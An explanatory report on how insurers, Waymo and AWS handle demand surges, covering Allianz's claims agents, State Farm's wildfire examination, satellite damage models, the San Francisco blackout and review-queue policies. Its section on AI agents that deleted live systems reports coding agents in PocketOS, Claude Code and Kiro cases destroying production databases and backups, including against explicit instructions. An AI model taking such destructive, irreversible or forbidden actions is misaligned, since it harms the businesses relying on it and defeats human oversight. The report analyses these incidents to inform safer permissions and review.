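Storms that wreck houses also cut the power to many others, so insurers receive large numbers of small claims for spoiled food. In July 2025 Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle food claims of up to AUD 500. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven AI agents:

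| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Planner | Starts and coordinates the work |
| Cyber | Oversees data security |
| Coverage | Checks that the policy covers spoiled food |
| Weather | Checks for a weather event that matches the claim |
| Fraud | Looks for signs of fraud |
| Payout | Works out the amount |
| Audit | Reviews the process and summarises the other agents' decisions |

A claims professional reads the summary and decides whether to pay. Because a person acts as approver, Nemo is a level 4 system in the scheme of Feng and colleagues. Allianz says a claim reaches this final review less than five minutes after it is filed.

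Allianz also reports an 80 per cent cut in the time to process and settle a claim. In one account it gives the old wait as four days or more. *For People. For Pets. For Trust* gives it as about seven days, and the new wait as less than a day. In April, Allianz Australia (2026) wrote that the system had been piloted in Australia and had "the potential" to reduce processing time, so the reported saving may not yet apply to claims from a major catastrophe.

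All these figures measure speed. Allianz's managers have dashboards that compare the agents' outputs with the outcomes of claims, but neither account gives an error rate. If the outcome is the handler's decision, the dashboard only measures how often staff agree with the agents, and a tired handler who approved every recommendation would produce high agreement even when the agents were wrong. A random audit by staff who hadn't seen the agents' recommendations would measure errors.

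The human sign-off could also become the bottleneck. If a storm brought 10,000 food claims and each sign-off took two minutes, one person would need 333 hours, or about 42 working days, to review them all. In two minutes, a handler can read the audit agent's summary but can hardly repeat the checks behind it. If the weather agent's data missed a storm in one suburb, every claim from there would contain the same mistake, and handlers who saw the claims one by one might not notice.

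Allianz sends possible rejections to experienced handlers, so a mistake like this should delay valid claims rather than automatically deny them.

An Allianz executive calls "human-in-the-loop" a core principle of all the company's AI applications, but the term can describe systems in which people don't approve each payment. In German pet insurance, for example, Allianz processed 49.7 per cent of claims fully automatically in 2025 and sent cases to staff when the system was uncertain. People can monitor such a system and step in.

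Suncorp, another Australian insurer, planned to use five AI agents for separate parts of its claims process, according to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*.

### State Farm after the Los Angeles fires

Regulators' examinations contain much better evidence about errors, though mostly errors by people. The two Los Angeles fires destroyed more than 16,000 structures, and State Farm received over 11,000 claims, about a third of the total, according to PBS's *California penalizes State Farm over its handling of insurance claims*. After survivors complained, the California Department of Insurance ordered a market conduct examination, a review of how an insurer treats its customers.

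Examiners picked 220 files at random from four groups:

| Group | Claims | Files examined | Alleged violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed claims | 5,336 | 70 | 71 |
| Open claims | 3,978 | 70 | 181 |
| Smoke and ash claims | 2,900 | 70 | 134 |
| Complaints made directly to State Farm | 87 | 10 | 10 |

Two general findings brought the total to 398 violations. PropertyCasualty360's *California cracks down on State Farm after probe finds systemic wildfire claims* (2026) reports violations in 114 of the 220 files, or 52 per cent.

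The sample overrepresented some groups of claims, but this had little effect on the average. If the groups don't overlap, weighting them by size gives about 1.7 violations per claim, compared with 1.8 in the sample. The department chose State Farm because of complaints, so the rate is weak evidence about other insurers. Without a similar examination from a quiet year, we also can't tell how much the fires increased State Farm's errors.

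Many of the violations concerned delay and paperwork. State Farm failed to send a required status letter, or sent it late, in 79 instances. It left out or misnamed someone on a cheque in 41 instances and paid an accepted claim late in 27. Examiners judged a settlement offer unreasonably low in another 20, and State Farm agreed on 15 of those.

### How much money was at stake

The examination of 220 claim files recovered $41,914.90 for policyholders. State Farm contrasted the roughly $40,000 in extra payments with the more than $5.7 billion it had paid after the fires, according to California Insider's *California Insurance Regulators Say State Farm Mishandled Wildfire Claims*. But the $5.7 billion covers all the claims, and examiners looked at only about one in 50. Scaled up to all the claims, the recovery would be roughly $2.1 million.

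The rough total excludes $96,039.53 that State Farm had underpaid one policyholder for lost rent. The company corrected the mistake before the department asked about it, so the money doesn't count as a recovery. Including it would raise the total to $6.9 million, still about 0.1 per cent of what State Farm paid. One file accounts for most of that estimate, so a different sample could have given a very different result.

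Unresolved disputes aren't in these totals either. In one, a restoration company estimated the cost of smoke damage at $159,287.50 and State Farm cut the estimate by $128,783.32. If the policyholder were owed a third of the amount cut, the sum recovered would double. The totals also don't measure delays. One man whose house had burned down gave State Farm a signed lease in April, but the company didn't validate his claim for $18,000 a month in rent until July.

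California's findings against State Farm are allegations that haven't been through a formal hearing. The company rejects any suggestion of "a general practice of mishandling or intentionally underpaying" claims, according to the Washington Examiner's *State Farm rejects California's allegations of mishandling Los Angeles wildfire claims* (2026).

### Human mistakes and software's part in them

State Farm attributed most of the violations it acknowledged to oversights by individual claim handlers. The California Department of Insurance did not name any automated system as a cause. But its examiners reviewed claim files, written procedures and complaints. They did not set out to test software, so they could have missed a fault in it.

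Some of the human errors recurred much as a software fault would. In at least 12 cases, State Farm refused to pay for environmental testing by citing a policy clause about its right to inspect a property. The clause concerns whether a property is insurable, and State Farm agreed that it was the wrong one to cite. Eleven notices gave people one year to sue when the law allowed two. Staff can repeat a mistake in this way when they share a template or a manager's instruction.

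Simple automation might have prevented several violations. A timer could have triggered the status letters, and software could easily have flagged the missing floor area that led one estimate to price vacuuming an attic at $0. In another file, the adjuster overlooked food spoiled in a power cut, the kind of loss that Nemo handles, and State Farm later paid $500 for it.

The department objected in 21 instances to State Farm's deductions for the age of parts such as foundations, framing and wiring, which normally last for decades. State Farm defended the deductions. An AI agent that applied the same reasoning to every damaged house would have been consistent, but it could have spread what the department considered an error to many more houses.

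### Florida's examinations after hurricanes

Florida's insurance regulator reviewed 324 randomly sampled claims that Heritage Property & Casualty had handled after Hurricane Ian. The regulator found slow payments, poor records and improperly licensed adjusters, My Leader Paper reports. Heritage agreed to pay a $1 million fine, according to Claims Journal.

In 2025 the regulator penalised eight more insurers a total of $2,075,000 for their conduct after Ian, Hurricane Idalia or both, as Elliott (2025) reports in *Commissioner Yaworsky Penalizes Companies Over $2 Million Due to Misconduct*. Some had used adjusters who were not properly appointed, and several had failed to pay or deny claims within 90 days. One company left required disclosure statements out of more than 60 per cent of the cases examined for Ian and more than 80 per cent for Idalia, which struck a year later. The higher rate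 after the second storm suggests a lasting fault in the company's procedures rather than a temporary overload.

Two fast-growing insurers, Kin and Slide, were later fined $250,000 each, according to Sellers in *Insurers slapped with quarter million dollar fines over hurricane claims handling*. The failings Florida announced concern staff, deadlines and documents, and don't show how accurately any insurer's software decided claims.

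### Damage estimates from satellites and drones

An insurer that can't send an adjuster to every street may estimate damage from aerial or satellite images. Researchers have mostly tested image models for this work rather than AI agents, although an agent could use a model's estimates when it prepares a claim.

Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, tested SIREN, a system that finds the buildings in an image, classifies the damage to each and counts them. They trained it on images from 15 disasters. On other images from the same disasters, its count of destroyed buildings was wrong by 1.1 per image on average. They then tried it on three disasters it had not seen and compared its counts with independent damage records, which for the fires came from California's fire agency:

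| Unseen disaster | Images | Average error in the count of destroyed buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Ian | 101 | 3.2 |
| Eaton fire | 131 | 8.0 |
| Palisades fire | 167 | 1.7 |

The images of unseen disasters each covered about a seventh as much ground, and the share of destroyed buildings differed, so the errors aren't directly comparable. A count can also be correct even when the model misclassifies individual houses, for example if it misses five destroyed houses and marks five intact ones as destroyed. An insurer could use that count to decide how many adjusters to send, but not which owners to pay.

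General-purpose models, which had no special training on the familiar disasters, did worse on them than SIREN. Claude Opus 5.5 was off by 1.8 destroyed buildings per image and GPT-6.1 Sol by 3.0. A program that always answered zero would have been off by 3.3.

A 2026 competition, described in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested damage assessment of individual buildings more directly. Teams had to outline every building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. They worked from an ordinary image taken before the disaster and a radar image taken after it, since radar works through cloud and smoke. On familiar disasters, the best team scored 0.513 out of 1. On a California wildfire and a Jamaican hurricane that were absent from the training data, that team scored 0.069 and the competition's winner scored 0.182.

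Every team that competed in both rounds did worse on the new disasters, and their rankings changed considerably. An insurer that picked the most accurate system on past storms could easily pick the wrong one for the next. The size of the drop varies between tests. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports a smaller drop on a new disaster, from about 50 per cent to under 40 per cent on a measure of the overlap between predicted and labelled damage.

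Partial damage is hard to judge even in a familiar disaster. *Damage-TriageFormer* (2026) grades roofs and structures from a single image taken after the disaster. It scored 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed damage and false alarms, but only about 0.33 for total roof damage.

### Images compared with inspections on the ground

Most tests compare a model's output with labels that people made from images, and those labels may also be wrong. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared people's labels for 15,814 buildings in satellite and drone images after three hurricanes. The satellite and drone labels differed for at least 29 per cent of the buildings. People labelled fewer buildings as having minor or major damage when they used satellite images, but they labelled similar numbers as destroyed from both sources. Satellite images may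 therefore be more useful for identifying total losses than for pricing partial damage.

Manzini and colleagues had no ground inspections to check the labels against. They found only two earlier studies that compared automated labels with such inspections. In the larger study, which covered 830 buildings, the model scored 0.81 or 0.86 out of 1 at separating damaged from undamaged buildings, depending on how the researchers converted the inspectors' grades.

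After Hurricane Laura, agencies in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on drone images instead of ground inspections. People misjudged the damage in the images, and as a result, houses that owners could have repaired were demolished.

A disaster can also degrade the images a model relies on. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*, describe what they believe was the first use of a drone-based damage model in a real emergency response, during Hurricanes Debby and Helene. At Dekle Beach, Florida, wireless connections were so poor that the drone team sent a lower-resolution version of its map. The researchers judged the model's results invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution map, 82.6 per cent of the labels changed. Misaligned building outlines alone changed 39.1 per cent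 of labels. A test on clean images would have missed both problems. The area was small, with 46 outlines to correct.

One sensible response is to let the software leave a building undecided. After earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, researchers used the platform described in *HASTE* (2026) to map about 72,000 buildings. They marked 3,000 cloud-covered buildings as unknown and recorded conflicts between images of the same building for later review. An insurer could send an adjuster to such buildings first.

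### Paying small claims without a check

For small claims, checking can cost more than it saves. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 food claims averaging AUD 250. Each claim takes ten minutes to review, at a cost of AUD 10, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of invalid claims. Reviewing every claim costs AUD 100,000 and saves that much only if at least 5 per cent are invalid. Below that share, paying every claim without review would cost less and free almost 1,700 hours of reviewers' time for claims from people with damaged homes.

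For a repair claim of AUD 50,000, by contrast, an inspection pays for itself even at a cost of AUD 500 if only 1.25 per cent of such claims are invalid.

The share of small claims that are invalid may not stay low once fraudsters learn that the insurer pays claims below AUD 500 without reading them. The insurer could limit each policy to one such payment per storm and still check a random sample of 300 claims. The checks would take 50 hours. If 5 per cent of claims were invalid, the sample would estimate that share to within about 2.5 percentage points.

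The calculation also leaves out underpayment, which insurers have less reason to look for because it saves them money. Someone who lost AUD 400 of food might accept AUD 250 within hours and never learn that the policy covered the rest. Some legislators want to require human review only for rejections, which would miss this case if the software recorded the claim as approved. The random checks should also test whether the insurer paid enough.

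Automated denial is riskier, because a policyholder who is wrongly refused has to notice the mistake and contest it while dealing with the disaster. Having a person review every possible refusal is a reasonable protection when there are few of them. But if faulty weather data made thousands of valid claims look doubtful, they would all go to the same handlers and create a backlog, as in the earlier storm example.

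Sending claims to people doesn't guarantee a correct decision either, as the State Farm files show. A fair test would compare agents with adjusters working on similar claims in the same disaster. Regulators could do this by recording which steps software performed in each file they sample. If 52 per cent of adjusters' files contained a violation, examiners would need about 270 files from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a lower rate of 40 per cent in agents' files.

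## Incident reports: the San Francisco blackout and software outages

Delays in human review are more urgent for driverless taxis than for insurance claims, because a taxi that waits even two minutes in a traffic lane can hold up an ambulance. Waymo's cars waited in traffic lanes during the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025. The fullest accounts are two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gave the city's side in February.

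Waymo's driving software is closer to an AI agent than the claims and benefits software was, because it acts step by step and requests human input only when its confidence is low.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A Waymo car that asks a remote assistant about a dark traffic light stays where it is until somebody answers. The two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
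| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals. By its account, the cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours. |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own buildings have lost power. Emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline. |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down. |
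| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a second fire. A Waymo car blocks one of their units, and at 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with the company. |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time that day. |

The blackout had already increased the city's workload. Emergency dispatchers took 3,978 calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose by 58 per cent. Dispatchers also had to call Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. These calls took more than two and a half hours in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

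### Counting cars and counting stops

SFCTA reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That is almost certainly the number of stops rather than cars, because only 829 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. A Waymo spokesperson's figures in The Voice of San Francisco also imply that some cars stopped more than once.

Waymo says that in over 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, somebody had to retrieve the car. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic, and some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

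Waymo said its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, that would be roughly one for every four crossings. So the software could usually handle a dark signal, but it failed often enough to block streets.

The city recorded far fewer incidents. SFMTA found 42 separate reports involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo car blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA says its staff put their emergency work ahead of writing reports, so the true number was higher. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city recorded at least four such incidents.

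### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer requests as they come in rather than watching particular cars. The figures describe February, so staffing on the night of the blackout may have been different.

One assistant for 43 cars could be plenty on a normal day. Suppose each car asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute. The fleet then sends 25 requests a minute, which keeps about 25 assistants busy. If the cars' requests are independent, that number will usually stay between 15 and 35, and all 70 assistants will almost never be busy at once.

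Suppose a blackout affects 500 of the cars, and each sends a request about a dark signal after every five minutes of driving. Those cars could send 100 requests a minute, and the other 2,500 would send 21. The 70 assistants would fall about 51 requests behind in the first minute.

This queue doesn't keep growing as the insurer's did, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. It levels off when about 250 of the 500 cars are stopped, each for about five minutes at a time. Requests from a sixth of the fleet are thus enough to overwhelm a team that is normally nearly two-thirds idle. To avoid a queue, Waymo would need about 121 assistants, almost five times as many as are normally busy.

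These request rates are invented, because Waymo doesn't publish the real ones. The calculation also assumes that assistants answer requests in a sensible order. Smith suspected that robotaxi companies are poor at sorting and reassigning requests when they have too many, which could make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

### Fewer questions from the cars

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request confirmation from remote assistance. It set up these confirmation checks early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and says they worked well in smaller outages. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can attribute dark signals to the outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars with this information "don't even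 need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. The company has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals.

In the example above, halving the requests from the blacked-out area would cut the total to about 71 a minute, which 70 assistants could almost handle. This would help nearly as much as hiring 50 more people, and it would take effect as soon as someone marked the region.

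But the change also gives the cars more autonomy during an emergency. The 7,000 successful crossings are only weak evidence that this is safe, since the cars presumably asked for help at the junctions they found hardest. Waymo could check its records to see how often assistants told cars to wait. If this was common, removing the checks would be dangerous, but if assistants nearly always told the cars to go, the checks added little except delay.

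The remedy is also specific to blackouts. After an earthquake, cars might request guidance about rubble or closed bridges, and information about a power cut wouldn't help with that. Smith points out that if the blackout had taken down all wireless communications, the cars couldn't have received remote help. They also couldn't have received a message about the outage.

### The case for more staff and an earlier stop

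Several critics argue that Waymo should have planned for a power outage. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "California loses power all the time." In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure. She and Philip Koopman want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman has also proposed mock disaster drills with city officials.

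SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and exercises to test those plans. It had already seen a problem during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble. The timeline partly supports him. The city received the most reports in the two hours after the suspension, because cars still have to get off the street after they stop taking passengers. A company that waits for a backlog before suspending service has to clear the streets with assistants who are already behind.

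An earlier suspension might not have prevented every obstruction. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way at 2:20, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests that Waymo describes, so the backlog can't easily explain that case. A faster way to keep cars out of emergency scenes might have helped more.

Stopping early has drawbacks too. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the city's supervisors that the company had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The power company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Suspending service at every dark signal would strand passengers during many small outages that Waymo's cars could have handled. But Waymo could have refused new trips while finishing those in progress, which would have reduced the number of cars on the road before the evening.

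### What companies would not disclose

To check whether 70 assistants were enough, a regulator would need to know how often cars request help. In February, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this figure: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All of them refused to give it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office.

May Mobility argued that its rate was changing quickly and that companies measure requests differently, so the numbers could mislead. This is a fair objection to ranking companies by their rates, but a poor reason to withhold the rate from a regulator who wants to compare a company's requests with its own staff.

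Markey's report covers latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant, in much more detail than the number of free assistants. Waymo gives a typical one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. That difference could matter when an assistant advises a moving car, but during the blackout cars stood still for two minutes or more, at least 1,200 times as long. The number of free assistants therefore mattered far more than their distance from the cars.

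The report also says federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had told Markey that its software could reject an assistant's suggestions. Hurrying assistants through a backlog might therefore shorten the queue but cause more mistakes like this one.

The design must also cover what a vehicle does while it waits for an answer. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if nobody answered, a truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). A taxi in a crowded city junction has fewer places to go, but if it can reach the kerb, a slow answer delays one passenger rather than all the traffic on the street.

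### California's new rules and the freeway ban

Waymo at first treated its blackout figures as trade secrets. At a hearing on 9 January, its representative declined to say how many cars had stalled (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later Waymo published the count voluntarily but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future. It also told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the new rules to address.

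The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules in April. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must then direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. The rules set standards for the training and qualifications of remote staff, but the DMV's summary doesn't mention a minimum number of staff for an emergency.

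Companies must now also report "immobilizations". California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes these as stops in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Each report must include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, which would have been useful to know after the blackout. But over 96 per cent of Waymo's 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on, so they wouldn't count as immobilizations, however long the car had waited for an answer. San Francisco has asked the Public Utilities Commission to publish the data it collects on those stops.

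In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways for reasons unrelated to the blackout. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and three drove into a closed section of Route 101 in one week. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the US, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas.

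The ban shows how the DMV's powers have changed. Under its 2018 rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now limit a company's road types, hours or number of cars, so it could order a smaller fleet during a blackout without ending the service.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Software engineers depend on automation to keep large online services running, but that automation can also prolong a failure. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a serious outage in its Northern Virginia data centres on 19 and 20 October 2025. None of the automation involved was an AI agent.

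The fault began in DNS, the system computers use to look up a service's address by name. One AWS program plans which addresses to list for DynamoDB, a database that many other services use, and another program puts the plans into effect. Resiliency Architect's *AWS N. Virginia Region Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a race condition between the two programs, meaning the result depended on which process finished first. One copy of the second program was running late and replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. The automation couldn't repair the empty entry, so engineers had to do it by hand.

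AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* puts the first errors at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the address entry as the cause, and the fault had also disabled some of the internal tools they needed. DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 am, but the whole event lasted until 2:20 pm, so about four-fifths of it came after engineers had repaired the original fault.

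The next problem was that customers could not start new virtual servers until 10:36 am, meetpateltech reports in *AWS Service Disruption in US-EAST-1 Region*. AWS manages its physical machines through short leases that software has to keep renewing, and many leases had expired while the database was down. When the database came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

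Automated recovery then disrupted the load balancers, which share traffic among servers. Load balancers use health checks to remove servers that have stopped responding, which normally protects customers from broken servers. During the outage, some healthy servers failed the checks because their network settings had not yet reached them, and the software repeatedly removed them and put them back. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy servers back into use.

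### Retry storms and alarm floods

The lease renewals are an example of a retry storm, like the one simulated in the SREGym tests. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If every request fails and the software immediately retries each one three times, the service receives 3,200. The original fault may last only a minute, but the service stays overloaded because most requests still time out and are sent again.

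Retries also multiply when services depend on each other. If three layers of software each make up to four attempts, one customer's click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests at the bottom layer. Engineers limit this by making programs wait longer after each failure, adding a random delay so that they don't all retry at the same time, and capping the number of attempts.

People retry requests too. During the blackout, staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 pm about the stalled car in front of the ambulance, and called again at 5:55 to ask when help would arrive. The second call took up time for both the caller and the hotline, and did not get the car moved. An automatic message with an expected arrival time might have made that call unnecessary.

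In an alarm flood, one fault sets off more alarms than the people on duty can read. If a database fails and 200 programs that depend on it each raise three alarms, an engineer who spends 15 seconds on each alarm needs two and a half hours to read them all. Nearly all describe consequences of the fault, and the one that describes its cause may be anywhere in the list.

Industrial plant operators have had this problem for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in 11 minutes. At one alarm every 2.4 seconds, nobody could have worked out what was happening.

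Grouping alarms by likely cause helps, as it did in the outage tests of AI agents, but only if the grouping is right. Waymo's new alert similarly combines hundreds of separate questions about dark signals into one warning about a blackout. If such a system grouped an unrelated fault with the first, staff might not notice the second fault until the first was over.

### AI agents that deleted live systems

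In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, along with its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, misinterpreted a routine task. The company was offline for 30 hours and lost significant data. OECD labels its summary as AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than an engineer's own report.

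The agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). An instruction like this works only if the agent follows it, but the backups would have survived whatever the agent decided if its account had lacked permission to delete them.

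Someone watching could not realistically have stopped the deletion, which took nine seconds. People in Yan's experiment needed about 12 seconds to judge a single action that was already waiting for their approval. For actions this fast, a person has to approve the command beforehand or be able to reverse it.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar accident while using Claude Code to update a website. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent erased the live site and a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had made the live system look like duplicates that were safe to remove. But AWS support staff helped him restore the data. He later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

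Four people told the Financial Times that in December 2025 engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change an AWS system, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder reports that a system customers use to manage their costs was interrupted for 13 hours, and that Amazon rejects this characterisation. A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

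None of these accidents happened during a known crisis surge, so they can't show that agents fail more often under heavy load. They do show how much damage one agent can do when it has broad permissions. In an outage, engineers have a strong reason to grant such permissions, because every approval delays the repair. Both the engineers and the agent also know less than usual about which parts of the system are working.

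### A surge of software flaws found by AI

AI has also created a surge in recorded software vulnerabilities. More than 100,000 were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic (2026) in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Finding a flaw has become much easier, but maintainers still have to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else.

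*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger marked 217 as fixed and listed another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Maintainers will have had little time to fix some of the recently reported flaws, but a gap this large suggests that maintainers are the bottleneck.

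Unlike a storm, this surge may not end. If a small team can handle 10 reports a week but receives 16, its backlog grows by about 300 a year, with no quiet period to catch up. AI agents could also write the fixes, but maintainers would have to review them too.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed. Maintainers could therefore safely ignore most reports if they knew which ones mattered. But with twice as many flaws recorded, about twice as many are exploited, and maintainers have to find them in a much longer list.

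### Who writes incident reports

The company that had the failure usually writes the most detailed account of it, because it has the logs, but it also has customers, regulators and sometimes lawsuits to think about. Waymo said in its filing that it suspended service because of conditions on the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company's co-chief executive and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Both accounts could be true, but they give different impressions of how well Waymo was monitoring its fleet.

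The cause of a failure can be just as contentious. After Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code had not caused it. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute without records of which person or AI tool made each change.

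Critics also have a stake in the outcome. Unions representing human drivers campaigned at the San Francisco hearings, and the city wants more control over robotaxis than state law gives it. The city's dispatch logs are still strong evidence, because staff created them to run an emergency service rather than to win an argument about Waymo.

Companies also choose which failures to report. AWS commits to a public summary when an outage has a broad and significant effect on customers, so smaller failures may never get one. Amazon reviewed the Kiro interruption internally, and the public learned of it from employees who spoke to a newspaper. Published reports will therefore overrepresent large disasters relative to the smaller failures that could serve as warnings.

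The failures that automation prevents are even less likely to appear in incident reports. Suppose an automatic recovery system handles 999 faults without anyone noticing and makes the thousandth much worse. Engineers will write a long report about the thousandth and perhaps nothing about the others, and a reader could easily conclude that the engineers should switch the system off. Waymo's count of 7,000 crossings is unusual because it includes successes, although the company had an obvious reason to publish it. To judge whether automation does more good than harm in an emergency, investigators would need a log of every time it acted, including when nothing went wrong.

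## Surge policies compared: autonomy limits, provisional decisions and later review

When a system defers more cases than people can review, the organisation has to decide how to handle the rest, and leaving them in the queue is one of the options. Mistakes harm different people under each option.

| Policy | Who bears the cost | Can the organisation undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Let cases wait | People with valid claims | It can pay them later but can't make up for the delay. |
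| Approve them | The insurer or the taxpayer | Rarely, as with pandemic benefit fraud. |
| Refuse or freeze them | People with valid claims, especially those who don't appeal | It can pay the people who come forward, but perhaps too late to save their homes. |
| Decide them provisionally | Both groups, in smaller amounts | Mostly, if someone reviews the decisions later. |
| Stop the service | Everyone who uses it, including people with simple cases | It can restart, but with a longer queue. |

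Stopping the system makes most sense when its own actions are the danger, as with robotaxis in traffic. For the insurer in the earlier storm example, stopping would add to the review queue the 45,000 claims a day that the system otherwise decides on its own. After ten days, about 590,000 people would be waiting, and the reviewers would need about 490 days to reach the last of them.

### Dividing up 1,200 reviews

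That insurer's system defers 15,000 claims a day to 20 reviewers, who have 9,600 minutes between them, or enough for 1,200 reviews of eight minutes. The insurer first reserves 200 reviews for a random audit of claims that nobody has checked. That leaves 8,000 minutes for the deferred claims, which it ranks by the harm a review prevents per minute:

chance that the system's answer is wrong × cost of a wrong answer × share of errors reviewers catch / minutes per review

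Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors. The other figures are also invented:

| Type of claim | Claims | Chance of a wrong answer | Cost of a wrong answer | Minutes per review | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency housing | 800 | 25% | $3,000 | 5 | $120 |
| Structural damage | 1,200 | 25% | $10,000 | 20 | $100 |
| Ordinary repairs | 9,000 | 20% | $2,000 | 8 | $40 |
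| Spoiled food | 4,000 | 10% | $250 | 4 | $5 |

In the time available, the reviewers check all 800 housing claims and 200 of the structural ones, which prevents $880,000 of harm. If they had started with the most expensive errors, they would have reviewed 400 structural claims and prevented $800,000.

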